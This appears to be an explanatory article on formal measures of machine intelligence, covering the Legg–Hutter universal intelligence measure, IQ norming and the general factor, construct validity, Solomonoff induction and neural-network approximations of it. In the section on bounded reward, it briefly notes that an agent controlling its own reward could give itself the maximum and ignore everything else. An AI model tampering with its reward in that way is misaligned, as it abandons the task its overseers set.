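# Formal measures of machine intelligence and whether they capture general problem-solving ability

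## Background: definitions, tests and what an IQ score means

A formal measure of machine intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence meant to apply to any system that takes in information and acts on it, whether that system is a computer or a brain. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed the best-known one and stated it most fully in 2007. Their formula gives a system a single number, its average success across all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Some researchers have built practical tests on the idea, and others dispute whether the number measures intelligence. A separate group gives AI systems the tests that psychologists wrote for people and reports the results as IQ scores.

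Comparing a chess program, a language model (a program that learns from a large body of text how to produce more of it) and a person requires a common scale. The chess program beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else. The language model can draft a contract in seconds, and the person can find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house. Human intelligence tests use questions chosen to distinguish between people, and these may not distinguish between machines. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of remembering numbers and doing sums, which people once considered hallmarks of intelligence but any computer can do easily. Psychologists write separate tests for children and adults, but this approach stops working when the subjects differ in their senses, their speed and the surroundings they operate in.

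Animal researchers faced this problem long ago. Rats learn some relationships far more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a tester who relies on visual tasks will underrate them. It is also unclear how to validate an animal test. Researchers can partly validate a children's test by checking whether it predicts school results, but if they judged animals by number of offspring, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth. Experimenters also cannot explain a task to a rat, so they reward the right behaviour with food and let the rat work out what to do. Legg and Hutter adopt this method for machines.

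### Defining intelligence and testing for it

A definition of intelligence states what the word means, while a test is a procedure that someone can carry out on a subject, and it may capture the definition well or badly. Legg and Hutter illustrate the difference with randomness. Mathematicians have an exact definition of a random infinite sequence, which is roughly that it has no significant regularity, so no method can compress it much. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a batch of checks, such as whether each digit turns up equally often. A sequence that passes them all may still have a pattern. For example, the digits of pi pass the usual checks, even though a short program can generate them.

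If passing the batch of tests replaced the exact definition of randomness, anyone who knew the tests could construct a perfectly regular sequence that counted as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define a concept as strongly and cleanly as possible, accept that testing for it will be imperfect, and work on the tests. Their own definition of intelligence can also be tested only imperfectly, because no computer can calculate its value exactly. This doesn't count against the definition, but it means that any score reported for a real system comes from a test, with whatever flaws the test has.

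Before writing any mathematics, Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and looked for common features. Most described an individual who interacts with an environment, succeeds at something there, and learns or adapts because the environment is partly unknown. Legg and Hutter summarized these features by defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

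Legg and Hutter's definition does not list mental abilities. They quote a well-known statement, signed by 52 experts, that does list them, including reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter do not dispute the list, but they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they leave open the possibility that another kind of system might achieve the same effect with capacities that people lack.

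Legg and Hutter illustrate the importance of "wide range" with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it. Learning also matters, because a system that solves a hard problem at once may only have experience with such problems, and one that needs an enormous number of attempts may be using blind trial and error. Legg and Hutter want to capture the ability between these extremes, which is how quickly a system adapts given what the problem allows.

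### Agent, environment and reward

To make the sentence precise, they use a set-up that was already standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI about learning from rewards. The *agent* is the system being measured, and the *environment* is whatever it interacts with. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can.

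Their illustration is the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent and the guesses are its actions. Everything else, including the tossing and paying out, is part of the environment. The observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

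With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses one averages 50 cents a round, while a player who always guesses two averages 25 cents. If each coin instead lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds and one head in only 32 percent. A player who keeps guessing one then earns half as much as a player who has noticed the bias and switched to two. Even this small game therefore rewards learning, and its description is the same whether the player is a child, a trained rat or a program.

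Every agent has the same fixed aim, but the tasks vary because each environment has its own rule for when reward arrives. A chess environment rewards a win, for example, and a maze rewards reaching the exit. To set an agent a new goal, the tester only has to specify a new environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that when an agent learns its goal from reward alone, a poor score could mean either that it was unable to do the task or that it never discovered what the task was.

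### Where an IQ score comes from

The French psychologist Alfred Binet produced the first modern intelligence test in 1905. It had 30 short tasks, such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits, and Binet compared each child's result with those of other children of the same age. The psychologist William Stern later turned such comparisons into a quotient, which gave the intelligence quotient (IQ) its name. A child's IQ was their mental age, meaning the age at which they performed, divided by their real age and multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since dropped mental age, which never made sense for adults, and IQ is no longer a quotient.

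It is a position in a crowd. The test's publisher first gives the items to a large sample chosen to resemble the population, a step called norming. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, describe how this went for the current edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which comes from the most widely used family of IQ tests. Between February 2023 and January 2024 the publisher tested 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90, matched to census figures for sex, ethnicity, education and region. The overall score combines seven subtests, among them defining words, copying patterns with blocks, completing visual patterns and turning symbols into code at speed. The publisher then places the scores of each age group on a bell curve with its average at 100 and a standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, of 15 points:

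IQ = 100 + 15 × (number of standard deviations above the average for one's age)

Someone who does better than about 84 percent of people the same age is one standard deviation above average and has an IQ of 115. Doing better than about 98 percent gives an IQ of 130. Scores are also steady. When 201 people took the test twice, about a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

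Scores on the same test depend heavily on the comparison group. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) scored every adult age group against the norms for people aged 25 to 34, and people aged 85 to 90 averaged 77.8. Against their own age group, they average 100 by construction. Scores also depend on when the norms were set. For most of a century Americans gained about three points a decade on these tests, a rise known as the Flynn effect, so the same performance earns a higher score against old norms than against new ones. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman compared the newest Wechsler tests with their predecessors and found that the gain had slowed to 1.2 points a decade. The age of the norms can matter legally in the United States, where the law forbids executing people with an intellectual disability and courts have adjusted IQ scores for outdated norms.

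Legg and Hutter consider a relative scale unsuitable for machines, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison group would change with every advance in technology. They want an absolute score that doesn't change when a new machine is added. An IQ reported for an AI system avoids this problem by using people as the comparison group, so it shows how the system's answers compare with people's answers.

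### The general factor

IQ tests combine scores on tasks as different as vocabulary, block patterns and symbol coding because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, as the psychologist Charles Spearman discovered in 1904. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes the largest check on this, John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 studies from the twentieth century. The tests correlated positively in every study, including those by researchers who had claimed to find no general intelligence. In each one, a single statistical factor, called the general factor or *g*, accounted for around 40 percent or more of the differences between people. The rest of the variation comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, from the particular test, and from error.

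Psychologists distinguish two broad kinds of ability. *Fluid* ability is the capacity to solve novel problems where learned knowledge does not help. A typical test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the shape that continues an abstract pattern. *Crystallised* ability is what a person has learned and can recall, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Older people tend to score lower than younger people on tests of fluid ability, but not on tests of crystallised ability. In the Wechsler data that Winter, Dale and colleagues analysed, average fluid reasoning was 100.6 among people in their early twenties and 83.5 among those in their late seventies, while verbal comprehension was 100.1 and 101.4. These are different people tested at one time, so differences between generations may account for part of the gap. Fluid ability is the closer of the two to *g*, and is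 nearly impossible to distinguish from it statistically.

Researchers still dispute whether these correlations show that *g* is a real mental ability that helps with every task. Kovacs and Conway (2019) point out that once all the correlations are positive, a general factor follows mathematically. The positive correlations are an empirical finding, but extracting *g* from them does not explain them. Kovacs and Conway propose that tests of every kind draw on overlapping processes, especially those that control attention. A weakness in those processes would lower scores on all the tests, so the scores would correlate even without a single ability behind them all. This fits the finding that the correlations are stronger among people with low scores than among people with high ones, which the simple picture of *g* leaves unexplained.

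Another account, called mutualism, holds that separate abilities help one another to grow. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) concludes that *g* would then be an index like the Dow Jones average, which summarises share prices but does not cause them. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* provides some direct evidence for mutualism. It followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, most of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started as better reasoners gained more vocabulary, a pattern that a single underlying factor does not predict. Two rounds of testing in one age range cannot settle the matter, and several of these explanations could be true together.

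The dispute affects how an IQ score can be interpreted. If *g* is a common cause, any sufficiently varied set of tests will detect it, much as different thermometers detect the same temperature. If it is an index, the choice of tests is part of what defines it. Van der Maas and colleagues accept this conclusion in their title, "Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously". Legg and Hutter reject defining randomness by tests in this way. In practice, large and varied test batteries rank people in much the same order, which limits how much the choice matters for them. On either reading, *g* summarises differences within a human population. Whether a population of AI systems has its own general factor is a separate empirical question.

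### Construct validity

Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly. Intelligence has no accepted standard to check a new test against, the way a new ruler can be checked against an old one, so the case that a test measures it has to rest on how scores relate to other things.

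Some of the evidence comes from the tasks themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on tests of language models, uses the term content validity for whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. More evidence comes from correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for scoring AI systems. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, a model's scores on them should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and more strongly than with scores for something else (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is harder to apply to a test of *general* ability, since general ability ought to affect scores on nearly every test. The score must still not reflect easier ways of doing well, such as having seen the questions before.

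Human IQ tests do fairly well by these standards. Deary and colleagues report that scores at about age 11 correlate with national examination results at 16, with correlations as high as 0.8 in some studies, and that IQ scores predict job performance moderately well. Few jobs involve completing patterns of shapes, so a test made partly of such patterns must measure something that matters outside the test.

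That inference depends on a fact about people so obvious that it is rarely mentioned. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests assume the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose algorithms for answering IQ questions. This is plainly true of a human, or even an ape, but it may not be true of a machine. A programmer could write separate routines for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, and the resulting machine might earn a respectable IQ score while being almost useless at anything else.

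A score would be evidence of general ability in a machine only if the tasks ranged widely and neither the system nor its makers had prepared for them. The score would also have to predict how well the system does on work unlike the test, and researchers would have to establish this with machines, because correlations found in people may not hold for them. Legg and Hutter would add that the test should measure learning while it happens. Standard IQ tests pose one-off problems and give no feedback, so they can miss a person who learns fast but has had little schooling. Psychologists have designed "dynamic" tests, in which the examiner responds to each attempt and the test-taker adapts, but these take a lot of the examiner's time and make the examiner's bias harder to keep out. A program can act as the examiner when the test-taker is a machine.

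## Solomonoff induction: predicting by weighing every program

Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, because the *k*th number is 2*k*. But Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its fifth number is 58. The longer formula is 2*k* plus 2(*k* − 1)(*k* − 2)(*k* − 3)(*k* − 4), and the added part is zero at the first four positions. Changing the 2 in front of the brackets can make the fifth number anything, so the first four numbers don't determine the next one.

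People answer 10 because it follows from the simplest rule that fits. Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is called Occam's razor. The Legg–Hutter measure applies the same preference by giving simpler environments more weight, so it needs an exact definition of "simple". That definition comes from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and Leonid Levin made mathematically rigorous a few years later. The theory, called *Solomonoff induction*, gives weight to every program that could have produced the data so far, with shorter programs getting more.

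### Simplicity as program length

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed set of rules and unlimited memory. A *universal Turing machine* can run any program, including one that imitates another Turing machine. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the data on a chosen universal machine, known as the reference machine:

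K(x) = the smallest length of p such that U(p) = x

Here *x* is the data, *U* is the reference machine and *p* is a program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Most strings can't be produced by a program much shorter than the string itself. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

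Switching reference machines changes the measured complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data, a result called the *invariance theorem*. Suppose A and B are both universal machines. Some program of *c* bits lets B imitate A, much as a compiler lets a computer run code written in another language. Putting those *c* bits in front of any program for A gives a program for B with the same output, so complexity on B is at most *c* bits more than complexity on A. The same argument works in the other direction, with its own constant.

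The constant hardly matters for a gigabyte of data, but it can outweigh everything else when the data are four small numbers. Someone could design a universal machine with a very short instruction for the polynomial, and on that machine 58 would be the simpler continuation. Legg and Hutter reply that the constant is small for reasonable machines, which is plausible, but the theory does not define "reasonable".

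### The universal prior

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any data. After each observation, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The *universal prior* gives each computable hypothesis a weight of 2^−K, where K is its complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. A hypothesis can involve chance, like a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time, provided a program can calculate its probabilities. No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

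Random bits lead to the same idea. If someone tosses a fair coin to write a program, the chance of writing a particular ten-bit program is 2^−10. The probability that a program written in this way produces output beginning with *x* is:

M(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

This sum counts every program that produces the data, but the short ones contribute most. Troiani and Murfet (2026) explain in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that the two forms agree up to a constant factor. The coin tosses might spell out the description of some other machine, with the remaining tosses serving as that machine's random input. *M* therefore gives any data at least 2^−d times the probability that the other machine gives it, where *d* is the length of the machine's description. Troiani and Murfet use this to show that *M* does almost as well as a very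 broad class of ordinary Bayesian statistical models. The penalty is the length of the model's description, and it does not grow with the amount of data.

### A worked example

Suppose only three programs exist. One prints zeros forever, another alternates 0 and 1, and the longest repeats the block 01011. Their lengths are invented for the example.

| Program | Length | Weight | Probability before any data | After 01 | After 01011 |
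|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros: 00000… | 2 bits | 1/4 | 61.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Alternating: 01010… | 3 bits | 1/8 | 30.8% | 80% | 0% |
| Repeated block: 01011… | 5 bits | 1/32 | 7.7% | 20% | 100% |

The weights add up to 13/32, and dividing each by that total gives the starting probabilities. The first bit is 0, as all three programs predicted, so the probabilities don't change. For the second bit, the zeros program predicts 0 and the other two predict 1, which gives 0 a probability of 61.5 percent. The bit is 1, which rules out the zeros program. The alternating program started with four times the weight of the repeated block, so it now has a probability of 80 percent and the repeated block has 20 percent.

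Both remaining programs correctly predict the next two bits, 0 and 1. They differ on the fifth bit, and their weights give 0 a probability of 80 percent. The fifth bit is 1, so only the program that repeats a block remains. In the full theory, infinitely many programs always remain, and the prediction is a weighted average of their predictions.

### How many errors the method can make

The reasoner in the example guessed wrongly twice before finding a five-bit program. In general, if an *N*-bit program generates the sequence and the reasoner always guesses the bit with more weight behind it, the reasoner makes at most *N* errors, however long the sequence is. Each wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^−N, because the true program has that weight and is never ruled out. The total can therefore halve at most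 *N* times.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, illustrate this with a program that generates an endless film. After making fewer errors than the program has bits, Solomonoff induction predicts the rest perfectly. This guarantee is remarkable for a method that starts with no knowledge of films, but it would allow nearly eight million errors for a one-megabyte program. It also does not limit when the errors happen. A sequence could follow a simple rule for a billion bits and then depart from it, so an observer can't be sure that the last error has happened.

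For a source that involves chance, the guarantee is about probabilities instead of right and wrong guesses. The error at each step is the squared difference between the probability Solomonoff induction gives a symbol and its true probability, summed over all possible symbols. Over an infinite sequence, the expected total error is at most *K* × ln 2, or about 0.69*K*, where *K* is the complexity of the source. Since this total is finite, the predictions must converge on the true probabilities.

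Changing the reference machine raises the limit on prediction errors by at most a constant. If a 500-bit program lets the new machine simulate the old one, the complexity of every source rises by at most 500 bits, so the limit on errors rises by at most 500. This reassurance holds for prediction but not for agents that act.

### Why no computer can run it

No computer can calculate *M* exactly, because it would have to identify every program that eventually prints the data. Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never finish. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one that matches the data. The running total approaches the true value from below, but the computer cannot determine how much weight is still missing.

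No computable predictor, however well designed, can succeed on every computable sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument for this that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by calculating the probabilities it gives to 0 and 1 before each bit, then choosing a bit to which it gave no more than 50 percent. The sequence is computable because a program can follow this recipe, yet the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff induction can succeed on every computable sequence only because it is not computable itself.

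### The no-free-lunch objection

The error guarantee favours sources with short programs because the prior gives them more weight, so it is not evidence that the world is simple. This leads to an objection based on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that no prediction method does better than any other when every possible problem counts equally.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that requires only counting. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and each possible answer is correct for exactly one in nineteen of them. A learner who predicts 0, thinking that every number gives itself, is therefore right for no more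 of these functions than a learner who predicts any other number.

The past success of simple rules doesn't show that they will work on the next problem, because the same counting applies when each past problem is treated as one observation and the next problem as the unseen case. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures that are each born with a randomly chosen function and die when they give a wrong answer. After three days of selection, the survivors have answered every question correctly, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Selection can improve their answers to new questions only if the original population already favoured some functions over others.

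Any defence of Solomonoff induction therefore needs a reason to favour short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that an appeal to simplicity is not enough, because a suitable description language can make any preference look like a preference for simplicity. They argue instead for comparing a predictor with methods someone could use. A method that already contains next year's sports results would predict them perfectly, but nobody has access to it.

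To make this exact, they let the reference machine consult a store of everything already available to the learner, such as a snapshot of the web. They score predictors by *log loss*, which is the number of bits of surprise at what happened: one bit for an outcome with a predicted probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and so on. Their Theorem 3 compares Solomonoff induction with any rival program on any data:

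Solomonoff's loss − the rival's loss ≤ information in the rival's code about the data + a constant

The information term is the amount by which Solomonoff induction's loss would fall if it also had the rival's code. It could then run the rival as one of its own hypotheses, and its loss would exceed the rival's by at most a constant. Any larger advantage must therefore come from information in the rival's code that Solomonoff induction lacked. If the rival's loss is 400 bits lower, its code contained 400 bits of information about the data, give or take the constant. A long code does not help by itself, since a million random digits unrelated to the data contribute almost nothing.

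Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing, and they conclude that no realistic rival can do substantially better. This does not refute the no-free-lunch theorems, because Solomonoff induction still fails on random data, as every other method does. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure that it will predict accurately, but their theorem gives a reason to use it without first assuming that the world is simple.

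I find two limits important in weighing that reason.

The comparison ignores computing time, so a fast specialised program could still beat any practical approximation of Solomonoff induction. Under the theorem, any large win by a rival also counts as prior knowledge, which makes the theorem hard to contradict but less useful for choosing between two methods in advance. Several philosophers, including Sterkenburg, dispute the claim that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard for learning.

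### Neural networks as approximations

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes on examples. When a network is trained to predict sequences from many different sources, it achieves the lowest possible average log loss by making the Bayesian prediction, with each source weighted by how often it appeared in training. Training on the output of randomly written programs should therefore push a network towards Solomonoff induction.

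Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this in 2024. They wrote random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and trained several kinds of network on the outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. They could not compare the networks with true Solomonoff induction, so they used a loose estimate of its loss, based on shortened versions of the programs that generated the data. Every network beat this estimate, and larger networks did better. They could make a stricter comparison on a simpler class of sources, for which the best predictor is computable. When trained on those sources, the largest transformer, the type of network used in most language models, matched that predictor, but it no longer did so on sequences four times as long as those in its training.

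Training on random programs also helped a little with other tasks, such as reversing strings. Peter Bloem had stronger results on real data in 2025, before Cowsik and colleagues' work. He found that networks trained only on the output of random computation predicted such data better as the networks grew.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) built on Bloem's work in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by training two networks together. One writes programs and earns a reward when the other is just becoming able to predict their output. The predicting network never trained on real data, although the researchers used some real text and DNA to choose its training settings. Its predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computing power.

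Networks trained on programs drawn from a fixed universal prior improved much more slowly. The fixed prior rarely produces anything interesting. The researchers searched 164 million programs drawn from it for five families of mathematical sequence and found only the simplest, in which each number increases by the same amount. The program-writing network had produced the other four, including the Fibonacci sequence, by round 512 of training. At the fixed prior's rate, the expected wait was more than 53,000 rounds. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold for larger networks.

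Training can also miss a simple solution. Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that worked well on new cases, but standard training methods starting from random settings failed to find it.

A network can be very close to the ideal predictor on average but far from it on particular sources. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose average log loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the ideal. Its extra squared error, averaged over all sources, is at most 0.69η, but its worst-case total error on a single source of complexity *K* is of the order of *K* + η2^K. If η is a thousandth of a bit and *K* is 30, the second term is about a million, while the ideal predictor's error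 is at most about 21.

These failures can stay hidden because complex sources carry so little weight in the average. If a certain opening string almost never appears in training, a network could guess at random for a long time after it and barely raise its average loss. But the network would then predict badly every time on a source that always begins with that string. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why AI systems can score well on benchmarks overall and still do badly in rare situations. Approximation also weakens the protection against a bad choice of reference machine. If the complexities on two machines differ by up to *c* bits, the guarantee for average error on the new machine includes a term of order 4^c × η, and 4^c is about a trillion when *c* is 20.

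Researchers disagree about whether large language models approximate Solomonoff induction. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, argue that training a huge model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited version of universal compression that improves with scale. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) correctly objects that good prediction does not show that a model weights programs by 2^−length, since a model can also predict well by picking up statistical regularities. Low loss is therefore consistent with approximating Solomonoff induction but does not establish it. Ebtekar and colleagues add that training data alone cannot explain success on new inputs, because the no-free-lunch argument also applies to networks. Some of the preference for simple patterns must come from the network's design and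 training method, and they cite early evidence that networks have this preference before they are trained on any data.

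## The Legg–Hutter measure: average reward over all computable environments

Solomonoff induction only watches a sequence and predicts it. An agent also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. The Legg–Hutter measure takes the weights that Solomonoff induction gives to hypotheses and gives them to environments instead:

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

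Υ is the Greek capital letter upsilon. π is the agent's *policy*, the rule it uses to choose its next action based on everything that has happened so far, and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the policy's *value*, its expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments have more weight.

### Policies and environments as probabilities

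The environment moves first. Each round, it sends an observation and a reward, which together form a *percept*. Legg and Hutter draw percepts and actions from finite lists. In one of their examples, a percept can be "warm" with a reward of 1 or "hot" with a reward of 0.3. The *history* is the record of everything sent so far.

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and it can use the whole history to do so. The definition does not limit how the policy works, so the agent could be a program that ignores its percepts and prints the digits of a constant, or a person pressing keys.

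An environment likewise gives a probability to each possible next percept. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, suppose the player has just guessed two heads. The percept "two heads, reward 1" then has probability 1/4, "one head, reward 0" has 1/2, and "no heads, reward 0" has 1/4. Every other percept has probability zero because the rules do not allow it.

The policy and the environment together determine the probability of every possible history, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The value is the total reward averaged over all these histories, weighted by their probabilities.

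### Why total reward cannot exceed 1

When a measure adds up reward, which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging only 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900.

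Researchers in reinforcement learning usually settle this with a discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 by which each reward is multiplied once for every round of delay. At a rate of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 at a hundred rounds. An agent with this rate has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter object that every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Each discount rate would also produce a different measure of intelligence, and they wanted only one.

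They considered a discount that makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older, but chose something simpler. They admit only environments that never pay more than 1 in total, however long the interaction lasts:

V(π, μ) = the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ≤ 1

Here r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. The sum is always finite, so it needs no discount. Rewards can still depend on time, but each environment now determines how. One environment can give a reward of 1 for winning a game and nothing afterwards, while another can halve its rewards every round.

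This limit suits an artificial game better than the real world, where there is no obvious reason for it to hold. Legg and Hutter reply that reward is an interpretation of the world's state, like the pain of touching something hot, and not something the world itself supplies. They say the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, and the limit would apply to that system. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment. They could not make it part of the agent, because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum and ignore everything else.

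### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter wanted the class of environments to be as large as possible, so they included every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate and whose rewards stay within the limit. If they had allowed every conceivable set of probabilities, most environments would have had no finite description and little structure to learn, and no computer could have run them.

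The restriction to computable environments still allows environments that involve chance, as the hypotheses in Solomonoff induction can. Known physics also fits. Quantum computers may be faster than ordinary ones, but they cannot compute anything an ordinary computer could not, given enough time. If physicists did discover an incomputable process, Legg and Hutter expect that computable approximations would still be accurate in a huge range of situations.

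The class is infinite, so the environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they want the measure to reward agents for using Occam's razor, at least on average. They include "on average" because Occam's razor can fail in a particular case, which they illustrate with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. After a few rounds an intelligent player answers yes every time, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

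The intelligent player does worse in this environment but better in the version where "yes" keeps earning rewards. Describing the thirteenth-round exception takes extra bits, so the version without it has more weight, and the intelligent player has the higher weighted score across the two.

### Complexity and difficulty

An environment can be complex without being difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with rich relationships between the agent's actions and its observations, but where the reward is always the maximum. The program that describes it is long, and the agent can rarely predict what it will see next. Yet every policy is optimal, including doing nothing. They call a problem difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex, and this one has a trivial solution.

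An environment can also be simple to describe but hard to master. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, give the example of Go, a board game whose rules fit in a few lines but whose strategy is enormously deep.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor applies to models of the whole environment. An agent in a new environment does not know which parts of it affect the reward, so it has to weigh explanations of everything it sees. An environment that gives the same reward whatever the agent does adds the same amount to every agent's score, so it does not affect comparisons.

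Schaul and his co-authors offer several answers to the objection that it seems odd to give the most weight to environments that need the least intelligence. Complex environments far outnumber simple ones, so their combined weight is substantial. If every agent masters an easy environment, the harder ones decide the ranking. The weighting also penalises narrow specialists, whom they compare to the stereotype of a mathematical genius who cannot tie his shoes.

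### A sum with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist does well in the two simple ones and badly in the complex one. A specialist gets full reward in the complex environment and almost none in the other two.

| Environment | Weight | Generalist's value | Added to score | Specialist's value | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
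| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1000 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.0188 | 0.1 | 0.0031 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.0010 |
| Υ | | | 0.119 | | 0.017 |

The generalist scores seven times as much as the specialist, although their plain averages are 0.5 and 0.4. An agent with full reward in every environment would score 0.157, so the generalist gets 76 percent of the maximum and the specialist 11 percent. The specialist's perfect result in the ten-bit environment adds less than a tenth as much to its score as its poor result in the three-bit one. If the generalist also earned full reward in the ten-bit environment, its score would rise by only 0.0009. It could gain as much by improving from 0.8 to 0.807 in the three-bit environment.

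These lengths depend on the choice of reference machine, and Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a different choice can reverse the ranking.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, point out that Υ equals the policy's value in one combined environment, which works like a lottery over the individual environments. In the example, the lottery picks the three-bit environment with probability 1/8, the five-bit one with probability 1/32 and the ten-bit one with probability 1/1024, and otherwise the agent gets no reward. The agent isn't told which environment it is in. The generalist's expected reward is 0.119. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, proved that a broad class of weighted measures can be rewritten in this way as performance in a single environment.

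The lottery must be random. Alexander (2019) proved in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that no single deterministic environment can measure intelligence. A deterministic agent always takes the same list of actions there, so another agent could replay that list, ignoring everything it sees, and earn the same reward. In the lottery, a fixed list cannot adapt to the environment that is drawn.

### How the measure ranks simple agents

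Legg and Hutter check whether the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly, starting with one that acts at random. This agent gets some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest regularity. They expect it to score lower than any other agent that is not trying to fail.

Deep Blue has a very high value in the chess environment. But that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward elsewhere because it can only play chess. Its score is therefore very low, like that of the specialist in the toy sum. Legg and Hutter do not say whether Deep Blue scores higher than the random agent. The answer would depend on what Deep Blue does when its input is not a chess position.

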